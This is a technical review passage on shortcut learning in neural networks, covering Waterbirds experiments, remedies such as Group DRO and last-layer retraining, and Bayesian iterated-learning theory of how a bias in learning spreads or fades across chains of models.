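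Experimenters trained networks on examples with one linear feature and 49 five-slab features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. To find out which features a network used, they shuffled a feature's values between examples, so that it carried no information about the label. When they shuffled the linear feature, the networks' accuracy fell to chance. Shuffling all 49 slab features at once changed neither the networks' accuracy nor their confidence. The result was the same with 249 slab features. But when the experimenters left the linear feature out of the training data, networks learned the slab features and reached 100% accuracy.

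An image version of the test placed a handwritten zero above each photograph of a car and a one above each photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit. Replacing the photographs at random had no effect, although one of the networks could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

In a further experiment, Shah and colleagues added noise to the linear feature so that it could predict at most 95% of the labels, while each slab feature (now with seven bands) still predicted all of them. The networks again relied only on the linear feature and got about 95% of the test examples right. Their training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, above the linear feature's limit. They had probably memorised most of the examples that the linear feature got wrong, as the Waterbirds network did. Combining several networks, or training them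 on deliberately perturbed inputs, didn't make them use the slab features either.

These datasets pair a very simple feature with very complicated ones, and few natural tasks have such a large difference in complexity. The Waterbirds network, for instance, correctly classified 60% of the images in its worst group, so it must have relied partly on the bird.

### Predictivity and availability

Shah's experiments compare features that differ in kind. Comparing features by degree requires separate scales for how well a feature predicts the label and how easily a network can extract it. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues call these *predictivity* and *availability* in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023). They point out that the measure of feature strength in *Gradient Starvation* mixes the two.

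Each example in Hermann and colleagues' experiments starts as two numbers, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut. A feature's predictivity is how often its sign matches the label. They kept the core feature's predictivity at 90% and set the shortcut's between 50% and 90%. They then turned the two numbers into an input of 100 numbers and varied availability at this stage. In most experiments, they multiplied the shortcut's contribution by a larger factor. In others, they passed the core feature through random nonlinear layers, which the network had to undo.

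Using the shortcut is not in itself a mistake here, because two imperfect features together can predict the label better than one. The experimenters therefore compared each network with the best possible classifier for the same data. They tested both on an even grid of 900 pairs of feature values, on which the two features agree half the time. If $A_s$ is the share of predictions that match the shortcut's sign and $A_c$ the share that match the core feature's sign, their measure of reliance on this grid comes to

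$$\text{reliance} = |2A_s - 1| - |2A_c - 1|$$

A network that always follows the shortcut scores 1, and one that always follows the core feature scores −1. If the predictions match the shortcut on 90% of the grid and the core feature on 60%, reliance is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The *shortcut bias* is the network's reliance minus that of the best classifier. When both features are equally predictive, the best classifier scores 0, so the bias in this example would also be 0.6.

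When two features were equally predictive, the networks preferred the more available one. If the difference in availability was large enough, they preferred it even when it was less predictive. When the shortcut was 64 times as large as the other feature and right 85% of the time, deeper networks were more biased than shallow ones. Networks with ReLU or tanh units were also more biased than linear networks with the same starting weights and training data. The linear networks stayed close to the best classifier.

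This last finding fits the worked example, where a linear model with no noise to memorise eventually dropped the larger cue. Hermann's inputs also contain no such noise. A linear model can offset a 64-fold enlargement with a weight 64 times smaller, so after enough training the larger feature's size gives it no advantage. Hermann and colleagues prove a version of this contrast between linear and ReLU networks, using several approximations.

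In images, a feature can be more available because it covers a larger area. The same team drew a circle and a square whose colours each predicted the label, and made the circle larger. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied more on the circle's colour even when it was less predictive than the square's. On Waterbirds, they fixed the bird's predictivity at 99% and varied the background's. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell much more steeply than it would for the best classifier.

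They concluded that the background is more available than the bird. Inferring this only from the network's behaviour would be circular, because availability is supposed to explain that behaviour, so they also changed the images directly. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of background and removing the background's colour each made the network more accurate on mismatched images.

### Group DRO

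Remedies for shortcuts also test explanations of them, because each remedy assumes a particular cause. Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds to study *group distributionally robust optimisation*, or Group DRO. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. Group DRO minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big]$$

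Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $P_g$ for the examples in group $g$ and $\ell$ for the loss. Suppose a group with 1% of the data has a loss of 2 and everything else has a loss of 0.1. Halving the small group's loss lowers the average by 0.01, but it lowers the Group DRO objective by 1. In practice, the algorithm updates the network on all groups and gives more weight to those whose loss has been high. The method requires a group label for every training example.

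With standard settings, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 76.9%, but on CelebA worst-group accuracy stayed at 41.1%. The networks had fitted nearly every training example, so no group had any loss left to reduce. Sagawa and colleagues then made the penalty on large weights 10,000 times stronger for Waterbirds, which prevented the networks from memorising the whole training set. Group DRO reached 84.6% on Waterbirds and, with a somewhat weaker penalty, 86.7% on CelebA.

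The same penalty made ordinary training worse. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 21.3%, and even on the training data the network got only 35.7% of the worst group right. A network that can't memorise the exceptions may get them wrong, because they hardly affect the average loss. These results support the view that memorisation helps a shortcut persist, but they also show that preventing memorisation is not enough unless the objective also gives the exceptions more weight.

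### Just Train Twice

Labelling groups takes a lot of work and requires knowing the cue. Just Train Twice, a method from 2021, tries to find the exceptions automatically. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe the procedure, which has three steps:

1. Train a first, weaker model in the ordinary way.
2. Collect the training examples that it gets wrong.
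3. Train the final model with extra weight on those examples.

The method assumes that the first model makes its mistakes mainly on minority examples. A fully trained network that has memorised these examples makes no mistakes on them, so the first model has to be weak enough to still get some of them wrong.

The assumption failed in tests on text. *UNMASK* leaves Just Train Twice out of its experiments on toxic comments because the first model, the language model BERT, got only about 3% of the examples wrong, too few for the method to work. *UNMASK* does apply the method to *natural language inference*, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. After training on one such dataset, BERT was 75.4% accurate on another, SNLI, with Just Train Twice and 80.1% accurate with ordinary training.

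Errors and minority examples often overlap. Dharmasiri and colleagues ranked training examples by how far a model's predictions were from the labels. On all five datasets they compared, this ranking picked out minority examples much better than chance. Ranking examples by how often the model learned and then forgot them was less reliable. Its average precision was 23.9% on Waterbirds, against 4.7% for a random order, but on the photographs in MetaShift it was 35.9%, against 30.4% for a random order.

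A second problem is that the hardest examples also include mislabelled and very unusual ones. Dharmasiri's team built small training sets with the same number of examples from each group. Training on the hardest examples in each group gave lower worst-group accuracy than training on random ones, although the cue was equally predictive in both sets. Giving extra weight to errors could therefore correct the group balance and still make the network worse.

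### Last-layer retraining

The last layer of a classifier computes a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers extract. Last-layer retraining, also called *deep feature reweighting*, changes only the weights in that sum. A developer first trains the whole network as usual, then retrains the last layer on a smaller dataset with equal numbers of images from every group, preferably images the network has not seen.

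According to Delzer and Bender, the method's inventors matched the performance of methods such as Group DRO using a balanced set a quarter the size of the original training set. Since the frozen layers can't learn anything new, the improvement must come from information they had already extracted. So the network had learned the core feature but gave it too little weight.

This is consistent with Shah's finding that networks ignored the complex features. Shuffling a feature tests whether it affects the output, and a hidden layer could still represent a feature that the last layer ignores. It's also unclear when the network learned the core feature; it may have done so during its earlier training on ImageNet.

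Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured how much each part of a network contributes to shortcut learning. They divided each of four kinds of image network into six blocks. They then trained two copies of each network side by side, one on clean images, in which the cue was not predictive, and one on skewed images, in which they made all but 1 in 128 examples follow the cue. They shared some blocks between the copies and trained the rest on the other kind of data, which produced networks whose early layers had learned from skewed images and later layers from clean ones, or the reverse.

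Training ResNet-18 on skewed Waterbirds images raised its error rate on clean test images from 2.1% to 18.2%. Training only the last layer on clean images removed 67% of this increase, bringing the error rate to about 7%. Across all the networks and datasets tested, this method removed between 67% and 88% of the increase.

In the opposite combination, where the earlier layers had learned from clean images and only the last layer from skewed ones, the error rate on Waterbirds rose by less than 1% of the full increase. On CelebA the share was larger, up to 17.5% in one network. So the last layer is a good place to repair a shortcut, but training it on skewed images does little harm unless the earlier layers have already made the cue prominent. No single block accounted for the whole effect. Networks encoded a simple watermark in earlier layers than they did gender, a more complex cue.

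Last-layer retraining does not change those earlier layers, so the shortcut could return if a developer later retrained the last layer on skewed data. Distillation experiments examine whether a student model that learns from the repaired network keeps the repair.

### Eight examples per minority group

These remedies have mostly succeeded on datasets with plenty of minority examples in the training set or in the validation set, which developers use to choose settings. Delzer and Bender tested them with much less data. They planted cues in datasets of 1,000 images so that 98% of each class followed the cue. Each minority group had eight training images and two validation images. They also used a natural dataset of ovarian follicles, where the smallest group had 93 training images. All networks started from random weights.

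The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. The last column covers counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), in which a generator edits images until the network's prediction changes. A teacher then checks whether the correct label has changed too. If not, the edit altered only the cue, and the image is added to the training set with its original label.

| Core feature and cue | Uncorrected | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO | CFKD |
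|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background brightness | 1.8 | 4.8 | 50.3 | 88.3 |
| Smile; opacity of a watermark | 7.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 | 51.2 |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital's image colours | 9.2 | 23.0 | 53.9 | 45.9 |
| Blond hair; gender | 38.2 | 35.8 | 39.4 | 52.1 |
| Follicle stage; follicle size | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

The results for the uncorrected networks are consistent with Shah's account of simplicity. The cue is equally predictive in the first four rows, but the networks relied almost completely on brightness and much less on gender. The tasks also differ, so the cue's complexity may not explain the whole difference.

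Last-layer retraining did poorly in the first four rows and best of all on the follicles, where it had more examples. The poor results don't prove that these networks hadn't learned the core feature, because the last layer was retrained on only 32 images, eight per group, all of them already used to train the network. Delzer and Bender chose this design to give every method the same data, and they say it probably put last-layer retraining at a disadvantage.

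CFKD had a different kind of advantage because its teacher, a stand-in for a human expert, was a network trained on balanced data. The results therefore suggest that expert judgement can make up for missing minority examples, but they don't show that CFKD would beat the other methods if all had the same information. With two validation images per minority group, choosing the best version of any method is also partly luck.

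### Tests on text and sound

People who write training examples for text datasets often plant cues without meaning to. In MNLI, a large dataset for natural language inference, the word "never" is more common in contradictions. *UNMASK* (August 2026) tests whether BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, use such patterns. A language model proposes patterns as short pieces of code that return true or false for any text, and a statistical test selects those that correlate with a label. A second stage rewrites texts to remove the pattern without changing the right answer. If the classifier then gives the associated label a lower probability, it was using the pattern.

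BERT used nine of ten patterns in MNLI, and RoBERTa used six. One of the strongest correlations in the data involved "always" or "every" in the first sentence together with "never" or "no" in the second, but it had no reliable effect on either model. In sentiment classification, replacing words that predicted the label with over 80% precision also did not significantly change BERT's answers.

The models differ more clearly on HANS, a test set in which two sentences share most of their words but the second often doesn't follow from the first. After ordinary training on MNLI, BERT scored about 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while RoBERTa scored 74.5%. RoBERTa's more extensive pretraining seems to have reduced its reliance on word overlap. It did not help with toxic comments, where the cue is a mention of a group such as a religion or a sexual orientation. RoBERTa's worst-group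 accuracy on that task was 55.7%, compared with 59.0% for BERT.

Retraining the last layer using groups that *UNMASK* had found automatically raised both models to about 72% on toxic comments. It gave no such benefit on natural language inference, and BERT's accuracy on MNLI itself fell by 3.4 percentage points. The frozen layers may not represent the relation between two sentences in a form that the last layer can separate from word overlap. If so, the description "learned but underused" fits only some tasks.

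In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (September 2026), Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes trained a sound classifier on recordings in which a target sound always occurred with another sound, such as applause with laughter. They tested it on recordings with and without the second sound. Their score is the average of the accuracy on recordings with the target sound and the accuracy on those without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

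The largest drop was for the sound of liquid, which had always occurred with female speech. The score fell from 0.847 to 0.579 when the speech was absent. It also fell for birds with wind (0.889 to 0.713), cars with male speech (0.897 to 0.767) and applause with laughter (0.943 to 0.868). It didn't fall for dogs with a ticking clock.

The two test sets contain different recordings of the target sound, so one set may be harder. That could explain some of the drops that Bolaños and colleagues attribute to removing the cue. A control classifier trained without the second sound scored 0.829 on liquid in both test sets, so difficulty can't explain the drop for liquid. The control classifier for birds scored 0.845 with wind and 0.762 without it, so about half of the drop for birds could come from harder recordings.

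None of these classifiers is a current general-purpose model. BERT and RoBERTa date from 2018 and 2019, and the sound classifier is a small network on top of a frozen audio encoder. Both studies use larger language models only to find cues. *UNMASK* also describes SpurLens, a 2025 method for multimodal language models, which process images as well as text. SpurLens compares a model's accuracy on inputs where a cue is naturally present or absent. This can reveal a correlation, but it can't establish that the cue caused the errors, because SpurLens doesn't edit the cue itself.

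### Cues that nobody planted

An experiment with a planted cue can show that a network will use that cue at that strength, but not which cues a natural dataset contains or how many. Group DRO and last-layer retraining have the same limit, because they balance only the groups that someone has defined.

Several cues can also operate at once. Dharmasiri and colleagues used three versions of a dataset of cars. Worst-group accuracy was 44.8% with a misleading background, 52.0% with a misleading object next to the car, and 16.8% with a mixture of cues. A researcher who knew only about the backgrounds would balance those and leave the other cue in place.

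Automatic searches can find some unknown cues. Without seeing the human annotations, *UNMASK* recovered six of the eight identity groups that annotators had marked in the toxic comments, but it missed "male" and "female". It can only find patterns that fit into a line of code, so it may miss cues such as writing style or topic. Delzer and Bender grouped images by which parts had influenced the network's answer. On four of their nine datasets, this didn't separate the images well enough to be useful, even though they knew which cue they were looking for.

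Bolaños and colleagues kept only the parts of each recording that most affected the classifier's answer, had six audio-language models describe them, and looked for recurring descriptions. This clearly exposed three of the four shortcuts they had found. For the fourth, birds with wind, it produced only "continuous sound". The control classifier had trained on applause without laughter, but it may have learned an unplanned shortcut from crowd noise. "Crowd noise" was one of the recurring descriptions for this classifier, and 21 of the 30 applause recordings they examined had crowd-related labels.

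## Theory of repeated learning

If every model in a chain is biased toward easy cues, that bias acts again in each round. Even so, a shortcut could become more common with each round, become less common, or stay at the same level. The outcome depends on details that look minor, such as how a learner chooses between two rules that fit its data and how many examples it gets. Most of the mathematics comes from research on language, where linguists wanted to know whether a slight bias in each learner could explain a feature that nearly all languages share.

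### A chain as a Markov process

Because each learner in a simple chain sees only its predecessor's data, the sequence of hypotheses is a *Markov chain*, a random process whose next state depends only on the current one. To find the probability that a learner adopts hypothesis $i$ when its predecessor held $j$, Griffiths and Kalish add up over every dataset $d$ that the predecessor might have produced:

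$$q_{ij} = \sum_d P(\text{learner adopts } i \mid d)\, P(d \mid j)$$

If many chains run in parallel and a share $\pi_j$ of them hold hypothesis $j$ in one round, a share $\sum_j q_{ij}\pi_j$ will hold $i$ in the next. The shares form a *stationary distribution* if they stay the same from one round to the next. If every hypothesis can eventually lead to every other, and the chains don't go round in a fixed cycle, the shares approach the same stationary distribution from any starting point.

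With two hypotheses, S for spurious and C for core, the calculation is short. Let $a$ be the probability that a learner adopts S when its predecessor held C, and $b$ the probability that it adopts C when its predecessor held S. The shares stop changing when as many chains move from C to S as from S to C:

$$\pi_S\, b = (1-\pi_S)\, a \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi_S = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

The distance from this value shrinks by a factor of $1-a-b$ in each round.

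Suppose S has a prior of 0.6 and C a prior of 0.4. Each learner sees two examples, and each example favours the predecessor's hypothesis with probability 0.8 and the other one with probability 0.2. For instance, a picture of a cow on a beach favours the body rule if it is labelled "cow" and the grass rule if it is labelled "no cow". The table gives the probability of each possible dataset and the resulting posterior.

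| The two examples | Probability if predecessor held S | Probability if predecessor held C | Posterior of S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both favour S | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| One favours each | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Both favour C | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.086 |

### Samplers return to the prior

A sampler adopts each hypothesis with its posterior probability. If its predecessor held C, it adopts S with probability 0.04 × 0.96 + 0.32 × 0.60 + 0.64 × 0.086, or about 0.285. If its predecessor held S, it adopts C with probability 0.19. The share of S therefore settles at 0.285/(0.285 + 0.19) = 0.6, the prior probability of S.

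Griffiths and Kalish proved that this always happens with samplers. Suppose the hypotheses in one round already follow the prior. The probability of seeing dataset $d$, averaged over all chains, is then $P(d)$, the same quantity that stands in the denominator of Bayes' rule. The share of learners that adopt $i$ in the next round is

$$\sum_d \frac{P(d \mid i)\,P(i)}{P(d)}\,P(d) \;=\; P(i)\sum_d P(d \mid i) \;=\; P(i)$$

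so the prior is a stationary distribution. The proof doesn't depend on what the hypotheses are or how much data each learner sees. More data per round slows the approach but leads to the same place. Statisticians use this procedure on purpose, under the name *Gibbs sampling*, to draw from distributions that are hard to compute directly.

In the example, chains that start from C hold S in 29% of cases after one round, 43% after two and 51% after three. In chains that start from S, the share falls from 81% to 71% to 66%. Samplers thus reproduce their own bias without exaggerating it, but they also lose what they learned from the original data. If those data strongly supported C, a developer comparing later rounds with them would see the shortcut grow and would be right to call this amplification relative to those data.

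### Maximisers can exaggerate a weak preference

A maximiser always adopts the hypothesis with the highest posterior. Here it adopts C only if both examples favour C. When the examples disagree, their evidence cancels out and the learner adopts S because the prior favours it. A learner whose predecessor held C therefore adopts S with probability 0.36, and one whose predecessor held S adopts C with probability 0.04. Over many rounds, the share of learners holding S approaches 0.36/(0.36 + 0.04) = 0.9. If the chains start from C, this share is 0.36, 0.58 and 0.71 after the first three rounds. Within one long chain, S lasts 25 rounds on average before a learner switches to C, and C lasts fewer than three.

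A slight preference for S, such as a prior of 0.51, would give the same result, because the prior only breaks ties. The share of S stays at 0.9 until the prior of S passes 0.94. Above that, even two examples against S don't outweigh the prior, so the chain never leaves S. With a prior of 0.49, ties go to C and the share of S settles at 0.1. Two populations of learners with almost identical preferences can therefore end up with opposite rules.

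Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007) drew attention to this effect in *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language*. Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths had already worked through an example in a conference paper with the same title. In their model, a language assigns each of four meanings, such as verbs, to one of four classes, such as sets of endings. The prior slightly favours regularity. Each of the four languages that use one class for all four meanings has a prior probability of 0.0058, compared with 0.0034 for a language that uses a different class for each meaning. These four regular languages together have only 2.3% of the prior, but maximisers end up speaking one of them 84% of the time if each learner sees three examples, and 58% of the time if each sees ten.

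*Natural selection for communication favours the cultural evolution of linguistic structure* (Smith and Kirby, 2008) compares a weak bias with a strong one in a smaller version of the model, with three meanings and three classes. The weak bias gave the regular languages 12% of the prior and the strong one gave them 30%. Samplers ended at those same percentages, but maximisers ended at 75% with either bias.

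The outcome of a chain therefore doesn't show how strong the learners' bias was. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* concludes that a feature shared by all languages need not reflect a strong constraint in the mind. Similarly, if every model in the last round uses a shortcut and the models are maximisers, the first model may have had only a slight preference for it.

Smith and Kirby also describe learners between samplers and maximisers, which raise the posterior to a power $r$ and then choose a hypothesis with probability proportional to the result. A learner with $r = 1$ is a sampler, and larger values bring it closer to a maximiser. In the two-hypothesis example, the share of S settles at 0.66 for $r = 2$ and 0.81 for $r = 5$, so a learner doesn't have to be a strict maximiser to exaggerate its bias.

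Griffiths and Kalish note that training a neural network by gradient descent can be interpreted as maximising. A language model picks its words at random, but this alone doesn't make it a sampler, because it can follow one fixed rule and still word each answer differently. To be a sampler, it must choose the *rule* at random. Cui and Yu (2025) tested language models in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* and found both sampling and maximising.

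### When data leave the choice open

If each learner in this scenario sees only one example, then in the long run half the chains of maximisers hold S, fewer than among samplers. An example that is right 80% of the time outweighs a 60% prior, so every learner follows its example and the prior has no effect. In *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation*, Smith, Perfors and colleagues (2017) likewise conclude from experiments and a Bayesian model that weak biases can have strong effects over repeated transmission, but that the relationship between bias and outcome isn't straightforward.

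With three examples per round, the share is again 0.5, and with four it is 0.87. The share alternates because odd numbers of examples can't produce a tie, which is a peculiarity of this case. More generally, a weak prior affects a maximiser's choice only when the data don't settle it.

In a dataset with a spurious correlation, most of the data do leave it open, as the cows on grass did. Griffiths and Kalish analysed such a case for learners who see one example per round. Let $s$ be the share of inputs on which the two rules give the same answer, and $\varepsilon$ the probability that a producer gives the wrong answer by mistake. A maximiser that slightly prefers S adopts it whenever its example is uninformative. The share of S settles at

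$$\pi_S = \frac{s + (1-s)\,\varepsilon}{s + 2(1-s)\,\varepsilon}$$

If the rules agree on half of all inputs and producers make mistakes 5% of the time, this is 0.95. If they agree on 95% of inputs, as the background and the bird do in Waterbirds, it is 0.997. The prior doesn't appear in the formula, and the result holds for any prior of S between 0.5 and 0.95. The outcome depends on the strength of the spurious correlation, which determines how often a learner falls back on its preference.

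### Ren's Proposition 1 and expectation-maximisation

In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) applied this theory to language models that learn from text by earlier models, and added a filtering step. In each round, a new learner updates the shared prior $P_0(h)$ on its predecessor's data. An "interaction phase" then rules out hypotheses that fail at some task, leaving a set called $H_{\text{eff}}$. The learner is a maximiser, so it picks the most probable hypothesis in that set and generates data from it. They state in Proposition 1 that after enough rounds, the learners' belief concentrates on a single hypothesis, a stationary point of the prior within $H_{\text{eff}}$, for example a local maximum.

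The proof compares the chain with *expectation-maximisation* (EM), a standard method for fitting a model when part of the data is missing. EM alternates between using the current hypothesis to infer what the missing data probably look like and picking the hypothesis that best explains the completed data. In a chain, the examples passed between learners correspond to the missing data. There are no observed data, so only the prior is left to maximise.

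If a learner sees $m$ examples and their average is close to its expected value, the hypothesis it picks is

$$h_t = \arg\max_h \Big[\log P_0(h) + m\,\mathbb{E}_{d \sim p(d \mid h_{t-1})} \log p(d \mid h)\Big]$$

The first term favors hypotheses with a high prior. The second favors hypotheses that agree with data from the previous hypothesis, and its weight grows with the number of examples.

### The switching condition

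This update also shows when a maximiser changes its rule. Suppose the previous learner held $h'$. The next one prefers $h$ on average if $h$ gives the bracket a higher value than $h'$ does. Moving the likelihood terms to one side gives

$$\log \frac{P_0(h)}{P_0(h')} \;>\; m\, D_{\text{KL}}(h' \,\|\, h), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(h' \,\|\, h) = \mathbb{E}_{d \sim p(d \mid h')}\left[\log \frac{p(d \mid h')}{p(d \mid h)}\right]$$

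The quantity on the right is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* of the data under $h'$ from the data under $h$. It measures how much evidence an average example from $h'$ provides against $h$. It is zero if the two hypotheses produce identical data and positive otherwise, so the averaged update can only move towards a higher prior.

If the data can't separate the hypotheses, the right-hand side is zero and even a slight preference determines the choice immediately. For example, four of the 260 languages in Griffiths and Kalish's simulations were compositional, meaning that they built words from parts, and each had a twin that produced exactly the same words but counted as an arbitrary list. In one setting, the prior probability of each list was about 1.5 times that of its twin. Maximisers never adopted a compositional language, while samplers did so about as often as expected from the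 prior.

A large $m$ has the opposite effect and can keep the chain at one hypothesis for many rounds. In the two-hypothesis example, the divergence between C and S is 0.6 × log 4, or 0.83. With two examples, the right-hand side is 1.66, while the logarithm of the prior ratio is only 0.41. On average, a learner whose predecessor held C should therefore keep C, but learners leave it 36% of the time because two examples are often misleading. With 20 examples, leaving C becomes rare and C lasts for about 385 rounds on average, so a developer who ran ten rounds would probably see no change.

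Majority examples add almost nothing to the right-hand side. If the two rules agree on 95% of inputs and producers make mistakes 5% of the time, the divergence per example falls to 0.13, and the condition holds for up to three examples. At 99% agreement, it holds for up to 15. Protection of the core feature therefore depends on how many minority examples reach each learner.

### Is amplification inevitable?

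Ren and colleagues call bias amplification "inevitable" for a model that keeps learning from its own samples. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* describes their result more strongly, as a proof that repeated self-training "monotonically amplifies prior biases", and cites Griffiths and Kalish's convergence theorem as the basis. But that theorem applies to learners that sample from their posterior, and these learners converge to the prior without amplifying it.

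Even maximisers don't always amplify prior biases, because the switching condition allows a chain to stay at a low-prior hypothesis if the data separate it well enough from the alternatives. Ren and colleagues recognise that too many examples slow the process down, but with discrete hypotheses the averaged update can stop altogether. Griffiths and Kalish mention that EM can likewise get stuck at a poor solution when the hypotheses are discrete.

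Ren and colleagues argue that even a chain with one example per round ends up centred on the hypothesis with the highest prior. The two-hypothesis case contradicts this, since maximisers with one example per round settle at a probability of 0.5 for each hypothesis. Even when the bias grows, it may not take over completely. With two examples per round, one chain in ten still holds C in any given round.

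Proposition 1 works best when hypotheses vary continuously. For a small change in the hypothesis, the gain in the prior is proportional to the size of the change, while the KL divergence is proportional to the square of that size. A small enough step towards a higher prior is therefore always worthwhile, and a larger $m$ only makes the steps smaller.

Suppose learners estimate how often a cue agrees with the label, and their prior is proportional to that rate, so that 80% agreement is twice as plausible as 40%. After seeing the cue agree in $k$ of $m$ examples, a maximiser estimates the rate as $(k+1)/(m+1)$. If the rate starts at 80% and each round has ten examples, the average estimate is 82% after one round and 92% after ten, and it approaches 100% with further rounds. With 100 examples per round, it is only 82% after ten rounds. Samplers with the same prior would move down towards the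 prior's average of 67%.

If the prior is flat, the maximiser's estimate is $k/m$. Each chain then drifts to 0% or 100% by chance, as in the earlier example of an 80% cue. Cui and Yu point out that this drift can mislead researchers who run chains to discover a learner's prior. Nearly all the final answers lie at the extremes, so the learner appears to favour them even though it has no such preference. They call this apparent preference a "false prior" and suggest repeating the experiment from different starting points, since the start affects the results of this maximiser's chain but not those of a sampler's.

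Ren and colleagues also argue that language models meet the assumption of maximising when they learn from examples in a prompt. Their proof assumes enough examples to rule out every hypothesis except the one that generated them. With that many examples, each learner recovers its predecessor's hypothesis, and the switching condition predicts no change from round to round when the hypotheses are distinct. This argument therefore can't by itself show that prompted models amplify their biases.

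### What a filter has to do

Ren's proof models filtering as a change to the prior. A perfect filter sets the prior of every hypothesis outside $H_{\text{eff}}$ to zero, and the EM argument then applies to the remaining hypotheses. The chain moves towards the hypothesis in $H_{\text{eff}}$ with the highest prior.

Ren and colleagues illustrate this with simulated agents that name four objects. The prior favours mappings with a short description, and the shortest one uses the same name for everything. Without a filter, this useless mapping became dominant. In other runs, each agent played a game in which a copy of itself had to identify an object from its name, and the agent learned from the successful rounds. A systematic mapping then became dominant, with one part of the name for colour and another for shape, whether the chain had started with arbitrary names or with one name for all the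 objects.

So a filter against a shortcut has to test models on cases the shortcut gets wrong. If developers test each model on ordinary held-out data where the cue agrees with every label, both S and C pass, and the chain drifts towards S as before.

An imperfect filter can still substantially reduce the share of S, because it acts in every round. Suppose a test catches a fifth of the learners that hold S and makes them adopt C instead. In the two-hypothesis example, this lowers the share of maximisers that hold S from 0.9 to 0.55. If the test catches half of the learners that hold S, the share falls to 0.26.

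### Several teachers

All of this assumes that each learner has one teacher. Griffiths and Kalish showed that their results also hold in very large populations, as long as each learner still learns from one randomly chosen member. A model trained on text from many earlier models does not meet this condition.

Smith (2009), in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, simulated samplers learning one of two languages in an infinite population, where each example could come from a different teacher and was correct 95% of the time. When each learner had one teacher, a language with a prior of 0.6 settled at 60% of the population. With several teachers and three examples per learner, it settled at 98%, even when its prior was only 0.51.

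This happens because the learners assume that all their examples come from one language. If two examples favour the first language and one favours the second, the evidence for the first is 19 to 1, although the examples are split only two to one. The more common language therefore spreads further in each generation. The language favoured by the prior doesn't always win. With a prior of 0.6 and three examples, it declined if it started with less than about 45% of the population.

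More data increased the exaggeration here. With a prior of 0.6, the favoured language reached 82% when learners saw two examples and nearly 100% when they saw five. Among the maximisers in Dowman's model, more data weakened the effect. Using larger samples could therefore reduce the exaggeration in one kind of chain and increase it in another.

The learners in Smith's model expect data from a single language but receive a mixture. Burkett (2010) showed that if learners can learn more than one language, and expect strongly enough that their teachers speak several, the outcome again reflects the prior, as it does in a single chain.

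### Evidence from outside the chain

In the basic model, no learner after the first has contact with the world. If one of the two examples in each round instead comes from a world where C is true, that example favours C with probability 0.8. The share of maximisers who choose S then falls from 0.9 to 0.69, and the share of samplers who do so falls from 0.6 to 0.40. If both examples come from the world, the shares fall to 0.36 and 0.29. Each learner then starts again from the prior and the same kind of evidence, so there is no real chain. The maximisers who still choose S are those whose two examples disagreed or both favoured S.

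Fresh inputs can sometimes help even when the labels come from the previous learner. Griffiths and Kalish assume that a hypothesis determines how to label each input but not which inputs are common. *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world* (Perfors and Navarro, 2011) drops this assumption. A learner with the grass rule might also expect cow-shaped animals to appear only on grass. An unlabelled photograph of a cow on a beach would then be evidence against the rule.

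They found that samplers then converge approximately to

$$\pi(h) \approx \sum_x P(h \mid x)\, Q(x)$$

where $x$ is the set of inputs that a learner sees and $Q(x)$ its probability in the world. This is the learner's average belief after looking at the inputs alone. If typical inputs raise the probability of C from 0.4 to 0.7, the chain settles near 0.7 for C. The approximation requires each learner's inputs to be representative, which is doubtful when the telling cases are rare and the samples small. Perfors and Navarro also tested the idea on people.

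Learners may also inherit a belief along with data, which resembles training that continues from the previous round's weights. If each learner in the example passed on its full posterior and added one example from a world where C is true, the evidence would accumulate. After three such examples, the odds would typically be about eight to one in favour of C, despite the initial preference for S.

*Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (Prystawski, Arumugam and Goodman, 2025) studies what happens when learners can't pass on their beliefs perfectly. The learners estimate the probabilities of three outcomes. Each makes one new observation and sends a compressed version of its belief to the next generation. When the connection carried less than about seven bits, later learners did worse than the first because they started from a confident but wrong belief. Between roughly 7.5 and 10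 bits, accuracy often fell at first, then recovered and levelled off. Above 10 bits, learning was almost as good as with perfect communication.

Learners who pass on their beliefs learn nothing about the world if they generate all the new examples themselves. Suppose each learner draws a hypothesis from its current belief, produces examples from that hypothesis and treats them as new evidence. The average belief in S over many chains stays at 0.6, but each chain drifts towards certainty. In the long run, six in ten chains are certain of S and four in ten are certain of C.

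### Sample sizes that grow

A chain of samplers with a fixed number of examples per round eventually returns to the prior even if the number is large, because each round carries a small risk of switching and the risks add up. Chazelle and Wang (2016), in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, showed that a slow increase in the number of examples can prevent this. Suppose the chain starts from hypothesis $h_1$, with prior $p_1$, and there are $n$ hypotheses in total. Every learner holds $h_1$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the learner in round $t$ sees

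$$m_t = \frac{4}{D^2}\,\ln\frac{n\,t}{\delta\, p_1}$$

examples. $D$ is a distance between the data under $h_1$ and the data under the most similar alternative. It runs from 0, when the two are identical, to 1, when they never overlap. The risk of switching falls exponentially with the number of examples. With this schedule, the risk in round $t$ shrinks in proportion to $1/t^2$, so the total over infinitely many rounds remains below $\delta$.

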